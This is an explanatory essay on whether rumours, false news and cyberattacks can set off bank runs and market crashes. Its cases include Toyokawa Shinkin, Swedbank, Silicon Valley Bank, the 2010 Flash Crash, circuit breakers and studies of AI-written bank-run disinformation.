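No run came before New Year 2000, so Y2K provides no evidence on whether a run would have brought down a sound bank. False rumours have sent crowds to sound banks several times since the 1970s, and the banks survived. Banks that fail after a run have generally been in trouble already, though economists still disagree about how much of the damage the run itself causes. The question matters for AI because a rumour about it could reach both sound and weak banks.

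### A joke about robbers

In December 1973, three schoolgirls on a train near the Japanese town of Kozakai were talking about the jobs they would take after leaving school. One was about to join Toyokawa Shinkin, a small cooperative bank, and her friends teased her that such places were dangerous, meaning that robbers might attack them. That night she asked a relative whether it was true. The relative asked somebody else, and within days the question had become a rumour that Toyokawa Shinkin was going bankrupt.

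*Case Studies of Bank Run in Financial Institutions* (Nagaoka and Takemura, 2008) reports that the bank was sound and that the local police later traced the rumour from person to person. A coincidence helped the rumour spread. A shopkeeper's wife had heard it, and then overheard a customer on her telephone ordering a withdrawal of 1.2 million yen. The customer knew nothing of the rumour and was withdrawing the money to make a payment, but the shopkeeper's wife took the call as proof. She withdrew 1.8 million yen, and she and her husband warned everyone they could.

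The run began five days after the joke. Customers made 1,650 withdrawals at the Kozakai branch, worth about 490 million yen, and took about 2 billion yen from the bank as a whole. Japan already insured deposits up to 1 million yen, but few people knew this, so the insurance did little to reassure them. The average withdrawal at Kozakai was about 300,000 yen, so many customers were probably withdrawing money that was already insured.

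The bank's first attempts to calm people made things worse. To save time, staff paid out deposits without working out the interest, and customers concluded the bank could not afford to pay it. When police arrived to manage the crowd, people said the police were investigating the bank. Nagaoka and Takemura credit the end of the run to measures including a signed notice in which regional heads of the finance ministry and the Bank of Japan jointly vouched for the bank. Toyohashi Shinkin, a nearby bank whose name differs by one character, had stocked up on cash in case people confused the two.

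They also describe a run that began with a chain email. In December 2003, a woman in her twenties wrote that Saga Bank would fail on the 26th. On the evening of the 25th, about 200 people queued at the cash machines in its head office, and others joined when they saw the queue. Customers withdrew 18 billion yen more that day than on the same day a year earlier. Saga Bank was sound too, and it survived.

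### Empty cash machines in Latvia

On Sunday 11 December 2011, customers of Swedbank, the largest bank in Latvia, began emptying its cash machines. Messages on Twitter and other networks claimed that its machines in Sweden and Estonia had already run out of cash. Other rumours, reported in Finextra's *Swedbank blames social media rumours for Latvian ATM panic*, claimed that the bank's Estonian business had been shut down and its Latvian chief executive arrested. None of this was true. Karlsson (2011) pointed out in *Don't believe the Swedbank collapse rumors* that Swedbank was very profitable. Its Latvian arm could also get cash from its Swedish parent, which could borrow from Sweden's central bank.

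Latvians had reason to be nervous, though, because three weeks earlier the authorities had taken over Krajbanka, a local bank that had failed. Many of the people withdrawing cash said that things had looked the same before Krajbanka's collapse, according to The Baltic Times' *Rumors hit Swedbank* (2011). Someone who can't read a bank's accounts has little way of telling whether its denial of trouble is true. A regional council also received instructions the day before the queues formed to move more than 1 million lats from Swedbank to the state treasury.

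By Monday morning, 126 of Swedbank's 298 cash machines were empty, as The Local reported in *Swedbank hit by 'Twitter-generated' Latvia panic* (2011). At noon about 20 people were queueing at a branch in Riga. One of them, a businessman, told a reporter he was confident everything was okay. He may have wanted cash for an unrelated reason, but his answer also fits the depositor in Diamond and Dybvig's model, who trusts the bank but joins the queue because other people are withdrawing their money.

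Customers withdrew about 30 million lats over those few days, or 1.5% of Swedbank's deposits. Oborune's *Merry Crisis and a Happy New Fear* (2011) later put the total at more than 36 million. Even the higher figure was far too small to threaten a bank with a rich parent company. The run mostly caused congestion at cash machines. One rumour was that it would soon be impossible to get cash from them, and the withdrawals made this true at more than two-fifths of the machines. Another rumour was that the bank was insolvent, which was false and remained so despite the withdrawals.

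The prime minister and Swedbank denied the rumours, and the bank made sure customers could still get their money. Within days business was returning to normal. Police opened a criminal investigation but had detained nobody by 14 December. The turbulence caused no lasting change in household deposits, according to the Bank of Latvia's *Financial Stability Report 2011*. The country's deposit guarantee fund had also paid out to Krajbanka's customers, so savers could see that the insurance worked.

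### Silicon Valley Bank

The run on Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups in California, started from real losses. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. The next day customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and by the following morning they had asked to withdraw far more. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March. Two days later the US government promised to repay every depositor in full.

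Most of the money in the bank was above the $250,000 that the government insured for each customer, so a smaller loss could start a run than at a bank with mostly insured deposits. The losses were also announced publicly, so each customer knew that the others had heard about them.

The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's directors and managers for failing to manage its risks. It also blamed its own supervisors, who had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had not done enough about those they found. Even so, weak fundamentals do not entirely explain the failure. Safe bonds repay in full if their owner holds them to maturity, so the bank might have survived for a while had its customers stayed. It would still have been weak, because it would have had to pay more and more interest to keep deposits that it had invested at low rates.

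### Did Twitter cause the run?

Patrick McHenry, then chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, called the run on Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) "the first Twitter fueled bank run". The order of events partly supports him. According to Cookson and Schiller (2023), in *The economists who studied the tweets that predated the SVB bank run*, tweets containing the bank's stock symbol, which investors use, jumped at about 9 a.m. on 9 March, and tweets using its ordinary name followed about two and a half hours later. But the bank had announced its losses the day before, so the tweets spread bad news that was already public.

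People tweet more about a bank that is in trouble, so the number of tweets during a run can't show whether they made it worse. *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures how much attention each American bank received on Twitter before the run, when nobody knew which banks would come under pressure. In the latest version of the paper, banks that had received a lot of attention lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value during the run. An earlier version put the extra loss at 6.6 points for the third of banks with the most attention.

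Exposure did the most harm at banks that were already vulnerable. It predicted larger withdrawals in the first quarter of 2023 at banks with the usual risk factors for a run, such as heavy losses and uninsured deposits. A burst of tweets about a bank also predicted a fall in its share price over the following hours, again mainly at vulnerable banks. The danger depended on how much attention a bank received, especially when users retweeted messages widely, and negative wording did not add to it. This fits the theory of public signals, since readers who see thousands of retweets on a message know that thousands of others have seen it too.

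This is good evidence that social media made the stress of March 2023 worse, but it doesn't show by how much. Banks that people discussed on Twitter before the run may have had customers who were younger, better connected or quicker to move money, and who would have left quickly anyway. Cookson and colleagues found that the other characteristics they measured did not explain the effect, but they could not measure everything. Share prices reflect what investors think rather than what depositors do, and the withdrawal figures are quarterly, so they can't show whether the tweets or the withdrawals came first.

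Tweets would also be an unreliable warning of a bank run. *Social Media Monitoring to Predict Bank Runs* (2026) analysed 160,000 tweets and found that their mood became significantly more negative before the runs on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend, but a sharp change was clear only for Silicon Valley Bank. A comparison group of banks that had no run showed the limits of this signal.

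### Can a run kill a sound bank?

In Diamond and Dybvig's model, fear alone can close a solvent bank, and many accounts of the Great Depression give panics a major role. Other economists think that the banks that fail in runs were mostly insolvent already or close to it. For a long time there was too little evidence to settle the question, because officials recorded every bank that failed but nobody kept a list of the runs that banks survived. Studies of failed banks alone therefore miss cases like Toyokawa, which survived its run.

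*Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) provides such a list for the United States from 1863 to 1934, when the federal government began insuring deposits. Correia, Luck and Verner used language models to search 372 million newspaper articles and found 3,984 runs on individual banks. (A January 2026 version counted 4,049.) They then matched the runs to the accounts of national banks, which had federal charters.

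A national bank had a 0.39% chance of suffering a run in a given year, rising to 1.4% in crisis years. Strong banks also had runs, though less often than weak ones. Their yearly chance was about 0.25%, compared with nearly 1% for the weakest tenth of banks, according to a summary by the same researchers, Liberty Street Economics' *What Do Over 3,000 Bank Runs Teach Us About Banking Crises?* (2026). "Weak" here means, among other things, that a bank had little capital and relied on expensive borrowing instead of cheap deposits.

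A run raised a bank's chance of failing that year by 38 percentage points, from a normal level of 0.89%, but most banks survived their runs. The outcome depended heavily on the bank's condition. In the weakest tenth of banks, 59% of those that suffered a run failed, while banks in the strongest tenth seldom failed after a run.

The most direct test of the panic theory uses runs unrelated to the bank's condition or the economy. Correia and colleagues found 53 runs on national banks that newspapers attributed to misinformation or confusion. About six of these runs (11 per cent) ended in failure, and the banks that failed were weak or fraudulent. Rumours like the one at Toyokawa therefore did occasionally bring down banks, but not sound ones.

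The standard models have trouble explaining why some banks survive runs. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, and in the usual version of Goldstein and Pauzner's, a run always ends in failure, because depositors who expected the bank to survive would not run. Correia and colleagues think a different theory fits better. Depositors cannot easily tell good banks from bad ones, so bad news about banks in general leads them to run on both. Runs that followed a run on another bank in the same city were less likely to end in failure, which suggests that nervous depositors were running on healthy banks. Failure was more likely when a run followed a wave of local business failures, presumably because the bank's own borrowers were failing.

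*Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026), a review of the research, notes that the receivers of failed banks usually recovered little money, which suggests that most of the banks that had runs were already insolvent. Government examiners who investigated failures also tended to blame bad loans. *Why Do Banks Fail?*, by the same economists, reports that in most failures depositors either did not run or ran on a bank that was probably insolvent. Research by Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, cited in the teaching notes *Bank Runs and Failures*, found that 22 American banks had runs in the spring of 2023, and that weak banks were again more likely to have them.

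### How the sound banks survived

Defenders of the panic theory can reply that sound banks survived because somebody helped them. Newspapers described banks borrowing from other banks, owners putting in their own money and trucks arriving full of cash. The bank closed temporarily in 28% of the runs that did not end in failure. In 11% of all runs, newspapers mentioned the local clearinghouse, an association of banks that could lend to a member or inspect its books. Toyokawa Shinkin had backing from the Bank of Japan, and Swedbank had backing from its parent in Stockholm. These cases show that a sound bank can survive a run with help, but nobody knows how many would have survived without it.

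Correia and colleagues use a small model to show how much a temporary closure might matter. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 90 and has 10 in cash, plus loans that will eventually pay 88. It is solvent, with 8 to spare. Then all the depositors run, a receiver takes over, and the loans lose a fifth of their value in the process. The loans now bring in 70.4, which makes 80.4 with the cash, so the bank cannot pay the 90 it owes.

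Suppose instead that the bank closes for a week while examiners check its books, at a cost of 5% of the value of its loans. The loans are then worth 83.6, the bank has 93.6 in total, and it can reopen. Being able to suspend payments lowers the loan value below which a run would sink the bank from 100 to about 84. Below 80, the bank is insolvent even without a run.

Those who blame panic can also argue that weak banks were not bound to fail, since 41% of the weakest tenth survived their runs. Some of the 59% that failed might have recovered if their depositors had stayed, and these are the banks that Goldstein and Pauzner's model describes. Low recoveries are also ambiguous, because a receiver who sells loans in a hurry gets less for them, so a bank that was solvent before the run can look insolvent after the sale. The 53 rumour-driven runs are a small sample, and reporters may have been less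 inclined to blame a run on a misunderstanding when the bank had just collapsed.

Korenaga, Nagase and Teranishi (2001) found both kinds of panic within a few weeks of each other in Japan's crisis of 1927. The first wave began in March, when the finance minister wrongly told parliament that the Tokyo Watanabe Bank had failed. The bank was still open but almost out of money, and his remark caused it to fail. They argue that this wave hit banks with bad assets, at a time when depositors could not tell which banks those were. The second wave began when the Bank of Taiwan closed, and ended when the government let all banks suspend payments. From statistics on banks in Tokyo and the records of those that closed, they conclude that the second wave was largely self-fulfilling in Diamond and Dybvig's sense.

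The evidence suggests that rumours alone rarely bring down strong banks that have access to help. They can destroy weak banks, including some that might have recovered. Help doesn't always save a weak bank. Eleven large banks deposited $30 billion with First Republic, another Californian bank, in March 2023, but it failed on 1 May.

Deposits and loans at the American banks that survived a run fell by about 7% of the bank's pre-run assets and stayed lower for more than four years, although at strong banks the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Runs on weak banks cut manufacturing in their cities by about 5%, while runs caused by misinformation had no significant effect on the local economy.

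This history is less reassuring for a rumour about AI, for two reasons. First, runs are now faster. Most of the remedies took days, and customers in 1907 had to queue at a counter. Silicon Valley Bank lost $42 billion in one day to customers who mostly did not need to leave their desks, and banknotes piled in the lobby do not reassure someone withdrawing through an app. Second, an examiner could establish from the ledgers whether a bank's loans were good. If depositors fear that attackers are about to scramble the bank's records, healthy accounts will not reassure them, and finding out whether the software is safe may take much longer than a week.

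### Rumours written by AI

A February 2025 study by two British firms, the research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper, described how an attacker could also use AI to write the rumour. The attacker could produce false news stories saying that a bank's customers would lose their money, or memes joking about its security, and then pay for adverts to spread them, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025).

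The firms polled 500 people in Britain about such material. After seeing it, 33.6% said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2% somewhat likely, Tech Monitor reported. The firms projected from these answers that £10 of advertising could shift up to £1 million in deposits, and that 1,000 adverts could persuade at least 405 people.

The poll shows that people find AI-written rumours alarming, but the projections are much weaker because they assume that people would do what they said they would. If 1,000 adverts led 405 people to move their savings, about four in ten adverts would have worked, which is hard to believe when most people scroll past most adverts. The people in the poll were shown the material and could say yes without having to act on it. A real customer would have to notice the story, believe it, and go to the trouble of moving money that the government probably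 insures. Before Y2K, far more Americans told Gallup that they would take out extra cash than seem to have done so.

The poll could also understate withdrawals, because respondents don't see other people withdrawing. At Toyokawa and Saga Bank, many people joined the run after seeing others do so. Depositors' actual behaviour is better evidence. At Swedbank, a vivid false rumour three weeks after a real bank failure led depositors to move 1.5% of deposits. That is far below the poll's 60.8%, although the two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is a share of money and the second is a share of people.

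The OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025) says the study describes a hazard rather than an incident, because no AI-driven run had taken place. Three teenagers started a run without AI in 1973, so banks were never protected by the difficulty of writing a convincing rumour. AI makes it cheap to send thousands of versions of a story to one bank's customers on the same morning. Judging by the American record and the events of 2023, such an attack would be most dangerous against a bank that was already weak and held a lot of uninsured deposits.

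## Flash crashes and false news in automated markets

On modern stock markets, computer programs place most of the orders and can cancel them within a fraction of a second. If many programs stop buying at once, prices can collapse even though nothing has happened to the companies. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, then regained nearly all of the loss in the next fifteen.

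### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

The crash began in Chicago, in a futures contract called the E-mini, which tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. In May 2010, one contract was worth a little over $50,000. Investors who own shares can sell E-minis as insurance, because they gain on the contracts if the shares fall.

Market makers are firms that offer all day to buy slightly below the current price and sell slightly above it, earning the difference. Traders call a good supply of such offers liquidity, whereas for a bank the word means having enough cash. In the E-mini market, no firm was required to keep making offers.

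Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, published the standard account of the crash that September, in *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Prices had been falling all day. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The program's target was to sell 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price.

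This rule used heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade many times a second and avoid holding large positions for long. Once they had bought as much as they wanted, they sold to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. Each of these trades added to the volume used to set the selling program's target. If the market trades 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program's target for the next minute is 900. If firms pass the same contracts around until the volume reaches 30,000, the target rises to 2,700, although no new buyer has appeared.

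By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. At 2:45:28 the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. CME Group, which owns the exchange, found that sales of 1,100 contracts had pushed the price down 12.75 points, about 1.2%, in roughly half a second. The gap between the best offers to buy and to sell widened from its usual 0.25 points to 6.5.

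An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still place, change and cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and then rose by more than 40 points.

Many individual shares kept falling. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in some of them, so orders went to other exchanges where there might be fewer buyers. Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent and returned to $39.51 in about four minutes, while Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash*). These prices came from "stub quotes", offers that firms posted at absurd levels because they had to quote a price but did not expect anyone to accept it. Small investors added to the selling through stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell automatically once a share falls to a set price.

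Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. By 3:08 the E-mini had almost returned to its earlier level.

### Why the buyers disappeared

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it, account by account. They classified 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders, which had done about a third of the trading earlier in the week. During the crash, these traders responded to price changes in the same way as before. The slower market makers responded differently, and some did not trade at all that day.

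The fast traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers never more than 1,500. Their combined holdings stayed below 6,000 on all four days, far too few to absorb an order to sell 75,000. Shortly before the pause, the fast traders also sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further. Kirilenko and colleagues therefore found little evidence that fast traders started the crash by changing their behaviour. But their usual behaviour, including selling contracts quickly, was harmful on a day when hardly anyone else was buying.

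These records cover completed trades, so they cannot show directly who cancelled offers or why. Trading firms told the regulators that their greatest concern was whether their data were correct, and that their programs stopped automatically when the data looked wrong. The finance professor James Angel told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that heavy trading had delayed market data that afternoon, and that it is rational for a firm that suspects a faulty feed to stop trading until it knows what is going on.

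Aldrich and colleagues found that, from about the start of the Flash Crash, reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 arrived later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to mark the reports as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Firms may have left the market because they no longer trusted their data, and returned when they could see which reports were old. But the rush of trading could also have caused both the delay and the crash, and Aldrich and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. If the first explanation is right, the Flash Crash was partly a precautionary shutdown, in which each firm reacted sensibly to a possible computer fault but their combined withdrawal left almost no buyers.

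### The sell order and the man in Hounslow

The large sell order that regulators blamed for the crash was enormous compared with what buyers were willing to keep. In the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers wanted to sell about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers wanted to buy, according to Kirilenko and colleagues. CME Group (2010) objected to the regulators' account, noting that the order's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's trading and less than 9% of trading while the order was running. These figures are correct, but they are weak evidence against the regulators' account, because the program was designed to stay near 9% of trading and much of that trading consisted of firms buying contracts and selling them again moments later.

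Other traders absorbed most of that difference, many of them probably by buying E-minis in Chicago while selling shares of the companies in the index in New York. A third paper called *The Flash Crash*, by Menkveld and Yueshen, suggests that this trading between markets broke down, which left the seller dependent on buyers in Chicago alone.

In 2015 the American authorities added another suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his home in Hounslow, west London. Sarao was a spoofer: he placed large orders that he intended to cancel, to make other traders think many people wanted to sell. His program kept several huge sell orders a few steps above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the program changed its orders more than 81,000 times on 6 May, and only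 81 contracts traded. The orders made up between 20% and 29% of all offers to sell.

Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing, and the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) puts his illegal gains over about five years at $12.9 million. Its statement of facts contains no claim that he caused the crash.

Sarao had also cancelled his orders at 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. Aldrich and colleagues, who studied the whole record of E-mini orders, found that orders so far from the market price had little or no effect on later prices, and they think it "highly unlikely" that Sarao caused the crash. They think a nervous market and one badly executed order are enough to explain it, though they can't rule out that some program stopped buying because it detected distant orders like his. On this evidence,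 the sell order was the most likely trigger, and Sarao's orders at most slightly reduced liquidity in a market that was already thin.

### Explosions that did not happen

No news explained the Flash Crash, but false news can cause a similar fall. At about 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, to report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow fell about 143 points, from 14,697 to 14,554, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). The S&P 500 fell 0.93%. Reuters estimated the temporary loss at $136.5 billion by applying that percentage to the total value of the companies in the index, though only people who sold near the bottom actually lost money.

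The AP disclosed the hack within ten minutes, and the White House denied the story, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). Twitter suspended the account after 15 minutes, by which time about 4,000 people had shared the message. The Dow had already recovered, about six minutes after it began to fall. Newsday (2013) reported that the S&P 500 fell and recovered in about five seconds, which doesn't fit the other reports. The S&P 500 finished the day up 1.04%.

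On 22 May 2023, a fake picture of smoke near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, spread from Facebook to Twitter accounts with millions of followers. The S&P 500 fell about 0.3% shortly after 10 a.m. and soon recovered. The Standard's *Bogus photo of explosion at Pentagon jolts stocks* described this drop as possibly the first time an AI-generated image had moved the market. The building in the picture was not the Pentagon, and the local fire department denied the story before 10:30.

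The second fall was a third as large as the first, and its link to the false report is weaker. Snopes (2023), a fact-checking site, says only that the picture "may have" caused the dip, and the S&P 500 often moves by 0.3% for no clear reason. A better fake might have done more damage, but the 2013 hackers caused the larger fall without AI, using only the password to an account that traders trusted and a single sentence. In both cases investors feared a bombing, not AI itself.

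### A run without depositors

A market maker's reason for leaving a falling market is much like a depositor's reason for joining a bank run. Suppose ten firms are each willing to hold up to 500 contracts, and someone wants to sell 4,000. If all ten stay, each takes 400 and sells them gradually over the next few minutes. If three leave, the other seven would have to hold about 571 each, which is above their limit. They would have to sell at a loss, and each would have done better to leave early. The tipping point is 20%, because once more than two of the ten firms have left, the others do better to leave as well.

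Market makers have a reason to leave early because their possible losses are much larger than their possible gains. A market maker who buys an E-mini and sells it one price step higher earns $12.50. If the price instead drops 12.75 points, as it did in the last half second before the pause, the loss is $637.50, or 51 times as much. The reasoning behind the bank's run threshold implies that the firm should keep buying only if the chance of avoiding such a drop is above 98%. Firms can easily believe this on an ordinary afternoon, but a two-minute delay in the data could be enough to raise doubts. The calculation is crude, since a quick firm can usually sell before the full drop.

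Diamond's point about false newspaper stories applies here. A trader who doubted the AP tweet in April 2013 still had good reason to withdraw offers to buy, because other people's programs might act on the tweet. A program that learns from such episodes may withdraw its offers sooner the next time.

Even so, a drop in offers to buy is not always a sign of a run. In April 2025, when new American tariffs caused wild price swings, the number of E-mini offers close to the market price fell by 90%, according to Global Trading's *S&P500 futures liquidity declined 90% at height of tariff turmoil*. CME Group replied that this was a reasonable repricing of risk. When prices swing widely, each standing offer is more likely to lose money, so a firm will make fewer of them even if it is sure that its rivals will stay.

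### Why prices recovered in minutes

A low price attracts buyers. An investor who thinks a share is worth $40 gains by buying it at $30, and each purchase pushes the price back up. A bank has no similar way to attract deposits during a run, because new depositors get no discount and may lose their money. This is probably the main reason flash crashes reverse by themselves, while a bank usually needs outside help to stop a run.

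A flash crash also does less damage to people's assets than a bank run. Unlike a bank in a run, Accenture did not have to sell anything when its shares traded at one cent. Market makers can return as quickly as they left, whereas a bank may be short of deposits for years after a run. The false reports of 2013 and 2023 were also easy to disprove. A spokesman can confirm within minutes that the president is unhurt, but it takes much longer to check whether a bank's loans are good.

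Some investors lose money permanently even when prices recover, because their lenders force them to sell while prices are low. If prices had stayed low until the market closed on 6 May 2010, forced selling could have continued the fall the next day.

Recovery also requires buyers who trust the prices they see. An investor who believes that a hacker or a faulty AI system is corrupting prices can't tell whether a share at $30 is a bargain or an error. This fear could keep buyers away until engineers had checked the systems, so prices might not recover as quickly as they did in 2010 and 2013.

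### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops or limits trading when prices move too far or too fast. Like a suspension of withdrawals at a bank, it gives people time to find out whether their fears are justified. It also gives market makers a chance to place new offers to buy at the same time, so that none has to be the only buyer.

The five-second pause of 2010 seems to have worked this way, since the E-mini stopped falling as soon as trading resumed. Aldrich and colleagues are less sure, because the reporting system began to mark late trades at almost the same moment. They suggest that the pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient.

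The United States had circuit breakers for the whole stock market, introduced after the crash of October 1987, but they did not trigger on 6 May. The first would have stopped trading if the Dow had fallen 10% from the previous day's close, but it fell only about 9% at its lowest point. After 2:30 p.m. even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading.

Regulators first added protection for individual shares. Within weeks they approved a trial rule that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price rose or fell by 10% or more within five minutes. Later in 2010 the SEC banned stub quotes, so market makers could no longer meet their obligations with an offer of one cent.

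In 2013, exchanges began to replace the trial rule with one called "limit up–limit down". For most large companies, it forbids trades at prices more than 5% above or below the average of the last five minutes. If the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. Under this rule, the exchange would have refused any sale of Accenture shares for a cent.

The rules for the whole market changed in the same year and now use the S&P 500. Trading stops for 15 minutes if the index falls 7%, for another 15 if it falls 13%, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. The Chicago exchange still has its own pauses for futures, which typically last two to ten seconds, according to the trading firm Topstep.

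Trading pauses can cause trouble for clearing houses, which guarantee futures trades and use market prices to work out how much cash each trader must provide every day. The National Law Review reports that CFTC staff advised clearing houses in 2025 to use their judgement when a halt or price limit means the last price no longer reflects the market.

### China's four-day experiment

The main objection to circuit breakers is that people who see one approaching may sell faster to get out before trading stops. Economists call this the magnet effect. A bank would cause a similar rush by announcing that it might soon suspend withdrawals.

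China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on Monday 4 January 2016. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. The index fell 5% that afternoon. After the pause, it reached 7% in about six minutes, and the market closed early. On Thursday the index fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening. When trading resumed, it reached 7% in about two minutes, so the trading day lasted less than half an hour, including the pause. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, saying it had caused a magnet effect and done more harm than good.

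The two thresholds were too close together. A 5% fall in the index paused trading for 15 minutes, and a further fall of 2% would lock everyone in until the next day. Anyone who might need cash therefore had a strong reason to sell as soon as trading resumed, and the pause gave them time to realize it.

Two days of trading are too few to show how much of the selling the rule caused. Investors were also worried about the economy, the falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders. Prices rose about 2% on the Friday, the first day without the rule, which fits the magnet effect. But Chinese shares then fell much further, and the Shanghai index ended January down more than a fifth, so the rule was not the only reason to sell.

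The American rules leave a wider gap between the two thresholds, from 7% to 13%. In March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread, the S&P 500 reached the first threshold on four days but never the second, even on the day it closed 12% down. A shorter pause gives people even less reason to rush to sell. In 2010 trading in the E-mini stopped for only five seconds, so a trader who sold beforehand would have got cash almost no sooner, and hardly anyone could have seen the pause coming in time to try.

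## Runs after a cyberattack

A cyberattack can start a run on a solvent bank because depositors who think its loans are sound may still fear being locked out of their money. While its systems are down, the bank may not know when access will return or whether its records are intact. Customers of other banks can't tell whether the same attackers have reached theirs.

Even an accidental fault can leave a bank short of cash. *Cyber Runs* (Duffie and Younger, 2019) recalls that a software failure in 1985 stopped the Bank of New York from delivering securities it had promised, and the bank had to borrow $23 billion from the Fed.

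### What depositors can't find out

Some cyberattacks leave more doubt than others. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) distinguishes between attacks that expose private data, block access to data, or corrupt it. Corrupted data could disrupt a bank for the longest, because the bank has to rebuild its accounts and settle disputes about what they should contain. Many American banks back up their account data through a scheme called Sheltered Harbor, but in 2019 it covered only about 70% of deposit accounts.

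A bank that finds nothing wrong may still be unsure whether it is safe. About a fifth of the cyberattacks in one consultancy's 2019 data went undetected for 300 days or more, according to Money and Banking's *Cyber risk financial stability and the payments system*.

Duffie and Younger describe how a run could spread from one bank to another. Customers of Bank B hear that attackers have hit Bank A, and conclude that Bank B is now more likely to be under attack too. Even if Bank B isn't under attack, each large depositor may expect the others to withdraw as a precaution, and so has a reason to withdraw first. Long relationships between banks and their customers usually slow a run, but Duffie and Younger doubt they would help much here. A company may move its payroll money to be sure of reaching it on Friday, even if it has no doubts about the bank's soundness.

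The attacked bank may be partly protected from a run. If it can't pay anybody, nobody gains by being first in the queue, so the attack works rather like a suspension of withdrawals. Eisenbach and colleagues point out that the danger then moves to the parts of the bank that still work, and to other banks.

### Could the largest American banks pay?

Duffie and Younger tested whether large banks had enough cash for such a run. They used figures from the third quarter of 2018 for twelve American banking groups, each with at least $250 billion in assets. They focused on wholesale deposits, which belong to companies, investment funds and other institutions. The twelve groups held more than $2.8 trillion of these deposits.

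The banks had liquid assets worth 78% of that sum. About a third of these assets were reserves, money held at the Fed that a bank can use immediately. The rest were mainly government bonds and mortgage bonds, which a bank has to sell or borrow against to raise cash. Duffie and Younger then applied three scenarios to an average "money-center" bank, a big lender central to the financial system.

| Scenario | Wholesale deposits leaving on the first day | Leaving within 30 days | Result |
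|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stress, as banking rules assume | 10% | 24% | The bank can pay |
| Adverse cyber run | 20% | 50% | The bank can pay |
| Severe cyber run | 30% | 75% | Moderate shortfall |

The shortfall in the severe case comes from the speed of the run. Reserves cover about 25% of wholesale deposits, so they run out on the first day, and Duffie and Younger assume that bond sales bring in no cash until the next day. In practice, the bank could borrow against its bonds the same day, and the Fed would probably lend as well. Duffie and Younger conclude that the largest banks could survive even a relatively extreme cyber run.

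Custody banks, which look after securities for investors, had less protection. Their liquid assets covered only about 50% of wholesale deposits, and their reserves about 17%, so even the adverse run would exhaust the reserves on the first day.

Duffie and Younger call their scenarios illustrative, since no cyber run of this kind had occurred. Younger worked for JPMorgan Chase, one of the banks in the sample. The severe scenario no longer looks far-fetched. In 2023, Silicon Valley Bank lost about a quarter of its deposits in one day without a cyberattack, more than on the first day of the adverse run. The test also leaves out the effect of hurried sales on bond prices. Duffie and Younger add that lenders who normally accept bonds as security might avoid an attacked bank for fear that an outage would trap their cash.

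### When one bank stops sending payments

A bank with plenty of cash can still cause trouble if it can't send payments. Eisenbach and colleagues, then at the New York Fed, modelled this using 2018 records from Fedwire, the Fed's system for large payments, which carried about $2.8 trillion a day that year. They replayed the year's business days, each time assuming that one of the five most active banks could receive payments but not send them.

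Other banks keep paying the attacked bank in this scenario, so cash builds up there and nobody can use it. A bank counts as impaired in the model if its reserves end the day more than two standard deviations below their average for the previous 30 days. On average, only 6% of banks became impaired, but they held 38% of all bank assets, not counting the attacked bank. The later journal version, *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), lowered the asset share to 31%.

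An impaired bank in this sense is unusually short of cash, but it has not failed and could borrow from the Fed. The percentages therefore measure how far the cash shortage would spread, not how many banks would fail.

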